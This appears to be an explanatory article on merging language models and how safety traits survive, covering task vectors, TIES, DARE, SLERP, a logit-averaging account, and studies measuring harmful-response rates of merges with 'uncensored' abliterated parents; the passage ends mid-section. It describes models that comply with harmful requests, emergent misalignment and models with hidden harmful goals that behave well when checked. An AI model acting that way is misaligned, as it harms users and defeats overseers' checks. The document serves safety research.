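# How merged language models inherit misalignment and safety failures

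## How language models are merged and how their safety is measured

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network responds. It needs no further training and usually no data, and the merged model is no larger than any of the originals. People who build on openly released language models use merging to combine abilities from different models. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to produce a model that can code in Japanese.

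A language model refuses to explain how to make a poison because its developers trained it to refuse, and that training changed its weights just as training on Japanese does. If somebody merges this model with one that no longer refuses, or one that gives hostile and deceptive answers, merging treats the safe and unsafe changes to the weights alike. Researchers therefore have to test whether the merged model is safe, and their results depend on which models were merged, how they were merged and what the researchers measured.

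### Fine-tuning and task vectors

Developers train a language model on a large body of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is additional training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples, such as maths problems or medical questions. In work on merging, the base model has often already had safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests.

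Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model gives the task vector, a list of everything the fine-tuning changed:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ stands for the full list of weights, billions of them in a typical language model. Adding a task vector to the base restores the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it pushes the base the other way, and Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, list this as a method for making a model forget a task. To merge several models, one multiplies each task vector by a coefficient λ and adds the results to the base:

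θ_merge = θ_base + Σ λ_i τ_i

In a toy network with two weights, suppose the base model is (1.0, 2.0). Parent A, after fine-tuning, is (1.4, 1.9), so its task vector is (0.4, −0.1). Parent B is (0.8, 2.3), so its task vector is (−0.2, 0.3). With both coefficients at 0.5, the merge is (1.0, 2.0) + (0.2, −0.05) + (−0.1, 0.15) = (1.1, 2.1).

That is the exact midpoint of A and B. The base has no weight in the merge when the coefficients add up to 1. If they add up to less, the base gets the remaining weight. For example, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.3 give a weighted average with weights of 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for the base. A safety-trained base is then in effect a third, aligned parent, which is easy to overlook when a paper describes merging two models. The coefficients can also add up to more than 1. With both at 1.0, the toy merge is (1.2, 2.2), which applies both fine-tunes at full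 strength and is no longer an average.

### Merge rules

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the common merge rules as one formula, θ_merge = θ_base + Σ λ_i f(τ_i), where f is the change a rule makes to each task vector τ_i before adding it. Linear averaging and task arithmetic both skip this change, but task arithmetic allows the coefficients λ_i to be chosen freely.

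Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) combines two models at a time, moving along an arc between them instead of a straight line. Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a somewhat shorter vector, and the arc corrects for this. In the toy case, SLERP gives about (1.11, 2.12) where linear averaging gives (1.1, 2.1). In real language models the correction can nearly disappear, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. The cosine similarity to the base, which measures agreement in direction and equals 1 for parallel vectors, was above 0.99987 in every layer. Their software treats anything above 0.9995 as parallel, so the SLERP and linear merges scored within half a percentage point of each other on all three tests.

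TIES first resets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), which merges up to 12 public fine-tunes of one base model, keeps only the largest 10%. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose all four changes in the toy example survive the trimming. On the first weight, A's +0.4 and B's −0.2 add up to a positive total, so TIES keeps +0.4 and discards −0.2. On the second weight, it keeps B's +0.3 and discards A's −0.1 for the same reason. With a coefficient of 1, the merged weights are (1.4, 2.3), and the change to each comes entirely from the parent that moved it further. Under linear averaging, the opposing changes would partly cancel. A parent with large changes can therefore affect a TIES merge more than its nominal share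 suggests.

DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the remaining ones so that the expected total stays the same. At a drop rate of 50%, A's change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8. At 90%, it has a nine in ten chance of becoming 0 and a one in ten chance of becoming 4.0. Over billions of weights the gains and losses roughly balance, and the thinned-out task vectors conflict less often. A second rule then has to combine the task vectors, and using TIES for this is called DARE-TIES. Every rule needs coefficients, which some practitioners choose with an evolutionary search that tries many merges and keeps those with the best test scores.

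Many fine-tunes leave the original weights untouched and add an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method, training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large weight matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 16 contains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Adapters take up little storage, so they suit phones and other small devices, the setting of *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026).

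Multiplying an adapter's two thin matrices together gives a task vector, so every rule above applies to it. Averaging the thin matrices before multiplying them gives a different result from averaging the products. If the two adapters are B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, the average of the products is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), while the product of the averages is ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂). The second expression contains each parent at half the strength it has in the first, plus two cross terms that appear in neither parent. If a study finds that a trait faded when adapters were merged, readers need to know which method it used before applying the finding to merges of whole models.

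### Why the parents need a common ancestor

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, rearranges the network's weights but does not change the function it computes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count (n!)^k such arrangements for a network with k hidden layers of n neurons each. Two networks from separate training runs will almost never share an arrangement, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated weights and typically produces a useless model, even if both parents were good. Fine-tuning both networks from a common base avoids this because each neuron starts with the role that pretraining gave it and largely keeps it.

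The distance between two models also affects how much damage averaging them can do. Song and Zheng bound this damage in terms of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss at the midpoint of two models exceeds the average of their own losses by at most (c/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where c limits how sharply the loss curves and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights. Fine-tunes of one base lie close together, so the bound is small. But it covers only loss on a given body of data. Refusals make up very little of what a language model writes, so a merge could predict ordinary text about as well as its parents while refusing far less often than either.

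Yang and colleagues describe two ways around the requirement. Some algorithms reorder one network's neurons to match another's, and other methods first retrain models of different designs into a common one. Most language model merges use neither and start from models that share a single base.

### How common merging is

Merges are a small share of the models people publish but a larger share of those they rank and download. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the largest public collection of models, counted more than 2 million public models at the end of 2025. Ma and colleagues put the number of merges on public hubs in the tens of thousands, without citing a source, which would be between 0.5 and 5 per cent of 2 million. That is consistent with the records of 1.86 million models, in which *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found considerably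 fewer merges than fine-tunes, adapters or compressed copies. These records miss any merge whose maker did not declare the parent models.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models on Hugging Face, the proportion was much higher, roughly 30% by Crisostomi's account. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) adds that merged models are often more popular than their parents. Part of the reason is that merging takes little compute. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source tool that many people use for merging, which runs on almost any hardware. By then, the tool had already been used to produce thousands of merges.

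### Three things called unsafe

The word "unsafe" covers at least three different failings in this literature, and a merge can have one without the others.

The most studied safety failure is failure to refuse, as when a user asks for instructions for making a poison and the model supplies them. The same model may be honest and helpful when answering innocent questions. "Abliterated" models are a common example. Someone has edited their weights to remove the internal direction that produces refusals, leaving the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

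A broadly misaligned model can give harmful answers even to harmless requests. For example, it might answer an ordinary question about boredom or money with dangerous advice or praise for tyrants. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as computer code with hidden security flaws.

Saying that a model has a harmful goal is a much stronger claim. It means that the model's behaviour across many situations serves some harmful end, including its good behaviour when someone is checking. Such a model could refuse every request for poison, while a model that provides the recipe may have no aim beyond doing what the user asked. There is no standard score for goals. Researchers have mostly measured refusal in merged models, and sometimes misaligned answers, but neither measurement establishes what goals a model has.

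### Scoring refusals and misaligned answers

To measure refusal, researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a second model, the judge, label each reply. The percentage of replies labeled harmful is the harmful-response rate, often called the attack success rate. Ma and colleagues used 400 requests from the HarmBench collection. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used 1,840 requests from four collections in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

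Some judges detect whether the model complied, while others detect whether the reply is harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared one of each on the same fine-tuned models and found compliance generally higher than harm, because a reply can engage with a dangerous question without containing anything dangerous. For their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

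Judges also make mistakes. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 replies by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of two judges, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.78. Llama Guard 3, a widely used judge from Meta, scored 0.42, and its harmful-response rates were 10 to 40 points higher. Ma and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if both judges flagged it, but this rule scored 0.66, lower than the HarmBench classifier alone. Merging a maths fine-tune into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to lower its harmful-response rate from 20% to as little as 9%, but they found that the drop came largely from how the judges handled requests for copyrighted text.

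The list of requests also matters. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, it scored as safer than before on one collection of requests and less safe on another. For these reasons, absolute rates from different papers are hard to compare. It is more reliable to compare a merged model with its own parents, using the same judge and the same list. Even then, fixed requests test only how a model responds to someone who asks plainly. Ma and colleagues found that they poorly predict how it responds to an attacker who keeps rewording the request.

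To test for broad misalignment, researchers ask the model harmless, open-ended questions, repeating each one many times. A judge model typically scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers discard answers below a coherence threshold, often 50, and report the percentage of the remaining answers that are misaligned, often defined as scoring below 30 for alignment. The coherence filter keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned. But if a merged model produces mostly gibberish, its result is based on the few answers left, so researchers should report the number of discarded answers alongside it.

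### Why capability belongs beside safety

Merging can damage a model, and that damage distorts safety scores. Ma and colleagues point out that a merged model that has lost its abilities may refuse everything and so look safe. A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph also can't explain how to make a poison, but this is a loss of ability rather than evidence of alignment.

Safety measurements can also overstate harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct output is a single letter. Accuracy on the task rose from 78% to 87%, while the harmful-response rate rose from 27% to 49%. Models trained this way also answered safety questions with single letters, many of which Llama Guard labelled unsafe. Task accuracy did not reveal this damage, so a capability check has to cover something other than the skill the fine-tuning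 taught. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, which rises when the output turns to nonsense.

### Dominant, diluted or unpredictable

Whether a merge has inherited a trait is a matter of degree, and it takes a yardstick to say how much is a lot. The proportional baseline is the score a merge would have if each parent's score counted according to its share:

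baseline = Σ (share of parent i × score of parent i)

If the base model keeps a share in the merge, its score is included in the sum too. The merged model's actual score need not equal this sum, because merging averages the models' weights, and a model's answers are far from proportional to its weights.

Suppose an unsafe parent has a harmful-response rate of 80% and an aligned parent has a rate of 10%. At equal shares, the baseline is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45%. If the merged model scores 70%, well above the baseline, the unsafe trait is dominant. If it scores 45% or 20%, the trait is diluted. Now suppose the first merge scores 70%, but replacing the unsafe parent with another that also scores 80% gives a merge that scores 15% at the same shares. The trait is then unpredictable from the parents' scores and shares, because the same values gave results 55 points apart. Showing unpredictability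 takes several merges, since a single surprising result could be dominance or dilution.

The baseline depends on each parent's share of the merge. If the unsafe parent has only a quarter of the weight, the baseline falls to 27.5%, and a merge at 45% would count as dominant. Chance also affects the measured rate. With 400 requests, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a merge at 48% from one exactly on a 45% baseline.

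Many papers report a simpler measure, retention, which is the merge's score divided by the score of the parent that carries the trait. For the merge at 70%, retention is 70/80, or 0.88. Retention does not account for what the other parent contributes. A merge that behaved exactly like the aligned parent would still have a retention of 0.13, because the aligned parent already answers a tenth of harmful requests.

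## What averaging weights does to a model's answers

Suppose one parent model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and the other refuses it 12% of the time. Choosing between their answers by coin toss would give a refusal 55% of the time, which is the proportional baseline for equal shares. Averaging their weights usually gives a different refusal rate. When both parents are close to a common base model, a simple approximation predicts that rate and helps explain why merging tends to preserve what the parents share and erase what only one of them has learned.

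### From weights to output scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token it knows, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

π(y) = e^z(y) / Σ e^z(y′)

Here z(y) is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

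Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, distinguish weight mixing, which averages two models' weights and runs the result once, from logit mixing, which runs both models and averages their logits. The two nearly coincide if the logits change in a straight line as the weights move away from the base. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) gives the usual first-order approximation, which for a weight change Δ is:

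z(θ_base + Δ) ≈ z(θ_base) + JΔ

The matrix J records how fast each logit changes with each weight. If parent B has share s and parent A has the rest, the merge moves the base by (1−s)τ_A + sτ_B, where τ_A and τ_B are the task vectors. Substituting this into the formula gives:

z_merge ≈ z_base + (1−s)Jτ_A + sJτ_B ≈ (1−s)z_A + s·z_B

So averaging the weights approximately averages the logits. Since a probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, and exponentials turn sums into products, the merged distribution is:

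π_merge(y) ∝ π_A(y)^(1−s) · π_B(y)^s

This is a weighted geometric mean of the parents' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The coin toss would give the arithmetic mean. The formula applies to each token given the text so far, so it does not hold exactly for the probability of a whole answer.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves a version that does not involve the base. It expands each parent's output around the averaged model. The parents' deviations from their average add up to zero, so the first-order terms cancel. The remaining difference between the averaged model's output and the average of the parents' outputs grows with the square of the largest distance between a parent and the averaged model. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) had made this argument for networks saved close together during training.

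If the coefficients do not add up to 1, the product also includes the base model's probabilities, raised to the power 1 − λ_A − λ_B. When both coefficients are 1.0, that exponent is −1, so the formula divides by those probabilities.

### A refusal example

When the opening words of a reply to a harmful request settle whether the model refuses or complies, the refusal logit is the score for refusing minus the score for complying. Parent A has a refusal logit of +4 and refuses 98.2% of the time. Parent B, the unsafe one, has a logit of −2 and refuses 11.9% of the time. At equal shares, the merge has a logit of +1 and refuses 73.1% of the time, well above the 55% average of the parents' refusal rates.

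| B's share | Refusal logit | Refusals if logits average | Proportional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | +2.5 | 92.4% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | 73.1% | 55.1% |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 37.8% | 33.5% |
| 1 | −2.0 | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The merge leans towards the more confident parent's answer. A's logit lies twice as far from zero as B's, so the merge leans towards refusal and the unsafe trait is diluted. An unsafe parent with a logit further from zero than A's would reverse this. If B's logit were −4, B would comply 98.2% of the time, and an equal merge with A would comply 50% of the time. At −8, B would comply 99.97% of the time and the merge 88.1%. On a test of 400 similar requests, these two unsafe parents would differ by about seven answers, but their merges would differ by about 150. Percentages near 0 or 100 change little as a logit moves further from zero, which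 is one way a merge can become unpredictable from its parents' scores.

The calculation also shows how a gradual change in weights can change behaviour abruptly. With parents at +10 and −10, raising the unsafe parent's share from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts refusals from 88.1% to 11.9%. If the software always picks the most probable token, the behaviour switches all at once. A merge of the original pair would refuse every time until B's share reached two-thirds, and comply every time beyond that. A harmful-response rate averages over many requests that switch at different shares, so it usually changes more gradually than the rate for a single request.

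The coefficients matter as much as the parents do. Suppose the base model has a refusal logit of 3, parent A has 4, and parent B has −2. With a coefficient of 0.3 for each parent, the merged model's logit is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.8, so it refuses 85.8% of the time. With both coefficients at 1.0, the logit is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, and the refusal rate falls to 26.9%. The rate falls because the merge now adds both parents' full changes to the base, and B's fine-tuning lowered the logit by 5 while A's raised it by only 1.

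### How well the approximation holds

In theory, the straight-line formula stays accurate throughout training only for infinitely wide networks. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* notes that it is often inaccurate at realistic widths, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the formula still works. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experiments that support the formula for pretrained language models.

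*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) measured the departure from linearity directly. The team trained adapters on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, while penalising distance from the starting weights, and compared each result with a linearised counterpart. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the divergence between the two sets of predictions (0 if identical) rose from 0.11 under the strongest penalty to 0.21 with no penalty. On film-review sentiment, it rose from 0.32 to 0.54. But a weak penalty on the sentiment task gave 0.58, even though that model had moved less than the unpenalised one, so distance from the starting weights is only a rough guide to the error.

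Larger models seem to behave similarly. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) examined the tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example affects a model's output on another. A perfectly linear model would have a constant kernel. The kernel changed in fine-tuned language models, but its direction remained stable, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features already present in the base model. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that an averaged model's internal features are roughly the average of its parents' features at every layer. At the last layer, this amounts to averaging the logits.

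Merges of 7-billion-parameter models also provide some evidence. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) made 36 blends of Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model built on it. The log-probabilities the blends assigned to a fixed set of texts changed continuously with their weights, and fitted the linear theory best for models close to one another. A continuous change need not be linear, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with averaged logits.

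Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, came closer to such a comparison. They built value models from Llama-2-7B to score possible next tokens for qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and used the scores to steer another model's output. Merging the value models gave nearly the same trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as averaging their scores. Averaging the scores was slightly better for helpfulness against humour with one kind of value model, while merging was better for two measures of summary quality with the other kind. These results support the approximation for parent models trained towards different goals, but the comparison used the quality of the final text, which can match even when the underlying logits differ.

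### When it fails

The approximation gets worse as the parents move apart. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, merged image classifiers that they had fine-tuned from one CLIP model with different training settings. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, averaging all the weights gave 79.97% accuracy and averaging the logits gave 81.19%. On five variants of the test with unfamiliar kinds of images, the order reversed, with 51.45% for weights and 50.77% for logits. They approximated the difference in loss as:

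L_weights − L_logits ≈ ½s(1−s)(V − C)

C is the curvature of the loss along the line between the parents, and V is the variance of the difference between the parents' logits, computed with the merged model's probabilities. The formula omits a scaling factor that adjusts the models' confidence. If the logits change exactly linearly along that line, V equals C and the two methods agree. The approximation tracked the measured differences well once Wortsman and colleagues excluded models trained at the highest learning rate, which had moved far from the base model.

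The argument applies only to models that share a common base. Reordering neurons to match can help when they don't, but Kiss and colleagues found that narrow image networks from separate training runs still had large loss barriers between them after this reordering. Even with a common base, long or aggressive fine-tuning can move the models' weights far enough apart to cause problems. Crisostomi shows that, under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the weights. Crisostomi uses this to explain why adding task vectors works and where it stops working.

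The formula does not hold for merge rules such as TIES and DARE, which alter the task vectors before adding them, so the merged model is not an average of its parents. Its logits may still respond linearly to the altered task vectors, but they can no longer be determined from the parents' logits. The same is true when an adapter's two thin matrices are averaged separately, because multiplying the averaged matrices creates cross terms.

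Small errors in the logits matter most when the merge is about equally likely to give either answer. In the refusal example, an error of 1 in either direction would change the merge's refusal rate from 73% to 50% or 88%. The same error would barely affect a merge with a logit of +8. How far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing therefore has to be measured along the path between the parents.

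### Why shared traits survive and unshared ones fade

The linear picture separates each parent's change in logits into a part c that both parents share and a part of its own, u_A or u_B. At equal shares, the merge changes the base's logits by:

½(c + u_A) + ½(c + u_B) = c + ½u_A + ½u_B

Averaging two parents equally leaves the shared part at full strength and halves each unshared part. With N equally weighted parents, each unshared part has 1/N of its original strength.

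The softmax can make a quirk nearly disappear after this modest weakening. Suppose a base model has a logit of −3 for some quirk, so it shows the quirk 4.7% of the time, and fine-tuning raises the logit to +3, or 95.3% of the time. Merging the fine-tuned model equally with a parent that kept the base's logit gives a logit of 0, so the merged model shows the quirk 50% of the time. If only one of six parents has the quirk, the merged model has a logit of −2 and shows it 11.9% of the time. If all six have it, the merged model still shows it 95.3% of the time.

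Competing quirks can bring out an answer that neither parent usually gives. Asked to suggest a snack, parent A answers liquorice 90% of the time, pickles 0.1% and apples 9.9%. Parent B has the same figures with liquorice and pickles swapped. Their geometric mean gives apples 62% of the time and the other two 19% each, because only apples have a reasonable probability in both parents.

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) proposed the contrast between shared and unshared knowledge and tested it on language models that are small by current standards. They taught BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added artificial shortcuts to part of the training data. One shortcut made the label depend on which of two special tokens appeared in the review. They trained each model until it scored above 95% on reviews where its shortcut gave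 the answer.

When Zaman and colleagues averaged two models with unrelated shortcuts in equal parts, the merged model largely lost both shortcuts but stayed accurate on ordinary reviews. They then trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had a second shortcut of its own. Merging them weakened the shared shortcut slightly and mostly removed the other two. Averaging six models with different shortcuts brought every shortcut close to chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly above that of the individual models. A single model trained on all the data together kept all but a few of the shortcuts.

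They next tested social bias, using tweets labelled with the writer's age and gender. They trained one classifier on data in which 80% of positive tweets came from young writers, and another on data in which 80% came from men. A merge lowered the difference in predictions between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063. It also lowered the difference in true positive rates from 0.088 to 0.028, which is the 68% reduction the paper headlines. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 87.1%.

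The age-biased parent had a share of only 0.3 in that merge, so retention of about a third is close to what its share alone would give. The gender result is stronger evidence that bias fades, because the gender-biased parent had a share of 0.6, yet the difference in predictions between men and women fell from 0.122 to 0.047, a retention of 0.39. Zaman and colleagues chose both shares to minimise the bias being measured, which makes the results look somewhat better. Training one model on the combined data reduced the gender difference further, to 0.033, because pooling the two sets made the gender ratio less lopsided.

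The clearest numbers come from their memorisation experiment, in which several GPT-2 models were each trained on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of them common to every model. The score compares how well the fine-tuned model and the original GPT-2 fit an article. A score of 1 means no memorisation beyond the original, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each model scored about 0.22 on its own articles and about 1.5 on articles that only the other models were trained on.

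| Models merged | Articles only one parent saw | Articles every parent saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

These scores can also be used to test whether a merge takes the geometric mean of its parents' probabilities. If the logits averaged exactly, rescaling the probabilities could only improve the merge's fit, so its score could not exceed the geometric mean of its parents' scores. For articles that one parent saw, that limit is about 0.57 with two parents, 0.79 with three and 0.92 with four, and every measured score is below its limit. The same reasoning would explain why the merge of three models predicted new articles better than any of its parents did. Its perplexity was 30.6, while theirs were about 35 to 36.

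To look for a cause inside the networks, Zaman and colleagues used Fisher information, which estimates how strongly each weight affects a model's predictions on a given set of examples. They compared which weights mattered in two models, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. For the shared skill of judging reviews, the overlap was 0.81 in one pair of models and 0.77 in another. For the models' different shortcuts, it was 0.69 and 0.68. They conclude that shared knowledge relies on similar weights and unshared knowledge on distinct ones. The difference fits that conclusion, but an overlap of nearly 0.7 is still far from distinct weights, and the comparison covers only two pairs of models.

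Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained models from one pretrained network on images with a small added patch that revealed the correct class. One model learned to read a coloured patch and another a patch of black-and-white noise. The first model scored 98.6% on images with the coloured patch. An equal average of the two models scored 65.0% on those images, only four points above its accuracy on images with no patch. When both parents had learned the coloured patch, the merged model scored 96.7%.

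The merge's score also fell steeply, as expected from the softmax. It was 90% when the parent that recognised the coloured patch had a share of 0.8, but 70% when that share was 0.6.

### Exceptions

A trait survives merging better when one parent model was trained from the other. Hess and colleagues also trained a model on the coloured patch first and then continued training it on the noise patch. A merge of the earlier and later versions scored 79.7% on the coloured patch, compared with 65.0% for models trained separately. The later version alone also scored 65.0%, so merging brought back a skill that it had mostly lost. The arithmetic suggests that this is because the merge keeps the first change in full and halves the training that overwrote it. The earlier version is the base plus τ₁ and the later one is the base plus τ₁ + τ₂, so their average is the base plus τ₁ + ½τ₂.

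Two parents can also behave alike for different reasons. In one of the BERT experiments, one model had learned that a special token indicates the label, while another had learned that it does so only next to a second token. Both scored perfectly on reviews containing both tokens, but shortcut accuracy dipped in models partway between them. Zaman and colleagues interpret this as one skill replacing the other. Matching scores therefore do not show that two parents share a trait in the sense that matters for merging. The same issue comes up later with parents made misaligned by different training data.

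Traits that only one parent has do not always fade. Merging a coding model with a Japanese one, for example, can keep both skills. A large enough change will still show after being halved. If fine-tuning had raised the quirk's logit by 10 instead of 6, an equal merge of two models would show the quirk 88% of the time. Coefficients of 1.0 apply each change at full strength, and TIES can keep one parent's change undiluted. Zaman and colleagues tested only plain weighted averages of BERT and GPT-2 models, so their results do not show what other merge rules do.

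The effect on safety depends largely on what the remaining parents inherited from the base. If the base already refuses harmful requests, a maths or Japanese fine-tune that still refuses them shares this behaviour with the aligned parent, and the unsafe parent's loss of refusal is the unshared change. If the base never learned to refuse, those fine-tunes resemble the unsafe parent instead, and refusal may fade in the merged model.

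## Merging one unsafe model with aligned ones

Averaging should limit the harm from a single unsafe parent when the base model already refuses harmful requests. But Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), the first team to measure the safety of merged language models, warned in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that merging passes on misalignment along with expertise. Their measurements support this warning for one pair of models and contradict it for another.

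### The first measurements

Each pair consisted of a general chat model with safety training and a specialist model that was much more likely to answer harmful requests. The first pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct and MAmmoTH2-7B, a science and mathematics model. The second was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model. Neither specialist was trained to misbehave.

Hammoud and colleagues gave every model 1,733 harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection and used Llama Guard 2 to label the answers. Llama Guard 2 is an earlier version of the judge that Ma and colleagues found flagged too many replies. The scores below are the percentages of answers labelled safe.

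| Model | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| General parent | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| Midpoint of the parents | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| TIES merge | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 72.9 | 89.3 |
| SLERP merge | 75.1 | 82.3 |

All three Mistral merges were 3 to 6 points less safe than their midpoint, while all three Llama merges were 9 to 16 points safer than theirs. OpenBioLLM was the less safe of the two specialists. It answered about half the requests unsafely, yet its merges were safer. Under TIES, retention of the harmful-response rate was 0.78 for MAmmoTH and 0.21 for OpenBioLLM.

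The midpoints are only a rough guide, because the parents may not have had equal weights. For TIES and DARE-TIES, the team tried coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 with three levels of trimming, and kept whichever merge scored best on science or biology questions, without considering safety. The paper does not list the winning coefficients. If MAmmoTH, the unsafe parent, had about 70% of the weight in the TIES merge, the score of 72.7% is exactly what the parents' weights would predict. Unequal weights less easily explain the Llama result, because even if OpenBioLLM had only a quarter of the weight, the proportional baseline would be 85.5%, which is still below 89.3%. When the team instead used an evolutionary search to choose coefficients for accuracy, most of these merges became less safe.

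Adding a third parent did not make the Mistral merges less safe. Hammoud and colleagues combined Mistral and MAmmoTH with WizardMath, a mathematics model that gave safe answers 80% of the time. The TIES merge scored 76.5%, about 4 points higher than with two parents, and the DARE-TIES merge scored 72.8%, about the same as before. Both were still below the three parents' average of 78.9%, and the coefficients were again tuned for accuracy.

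Hammoud and colleagues also tested a merge that a member of the public had made from seven Mistral-based models and posted on Hugging Face, where people had downloaded it more than 3,000 times by June 2024. The parents scored between 61.8% and 93.0%, with an average of 77.5%. The merge scored 53.0%, lower than any parent. Three of the seven parents scored close to 62%, so the result can't be attributed to a single bad model. An average of logits would not normally fall outside the parents' range, but a merge can if its coefficients add up to more than 1. Hammoud and colleagues did not look for the cause.

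### A controlled test on three base models

Two years later, Ma and colleagues removed the uncertainty about shares. Their benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, includes 120 merges, covering every combination of three safety-trained base models, two parents for each base, four merge rules and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. For each base, one parent was a mathematics adapter that the team trained, and the other was a public "uncensored" model made by abliterating that base.

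Every merge in the grid adds a single task vector to the base, so the coefficient is the parent's share and the base makes up the rest. At a coefficient of 1 the merge is essentially the parent, so a proportional baseline runs from the base's harmful-response rate at 0 to the merge's rate at 1. The table shows harmful-response rates on 400 requests for merges with the uncensored parent, averaged over the four rules, with the baseline in brackets.

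| Uncensored parent's share | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 17.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 25.7 (27.7) | 19.4 (24.3) | 51.3 (51.5) |
| 0.4 | 32.8 (35.9) | 24.5 (31.6) | 56.9 (54.8) |
| 0.6 | 47.2 (44.2) | 30.3 (38.9) | 59.7 (58.0) |
| 0.8 | 58.4 (52.4) | 38.6 (46.2) | 62.4 (61.2) |
| 1 | 60.6 | 53.6 | 64.5 |

On all three bases, the rate rose with every increase in the uncensored parent's share, but a small share never dominated the merge. On Llama, every merge diluted the unsafe trait, with rates 5 to 9 points below the baseline, and the rate jumped 15 points as the share rose from 0.8 to 1. On Qwen, the rate was slightly below the baseline at low shares and 6 points above it at a share of 0.8. Mistral stayed within about two points of its baseline. Given a margin of error of about five points, the Llama gaps in the middle of the range are fairly reliable,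 but most of the Qwen gaps are not.

These curves fit the logit explanation reasonably well. A merge lags behind the baseline, as Llama's does, when the base model refuses by a larger margin than the unsafe parent complies. Qwen's curve has the shape expected if many requests switch from refusal to compliance at around the same share.

Damage to the models does not explain the rise. At a share of 0.6, the Qwen merge complied more readily but still solved 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the same as its base.

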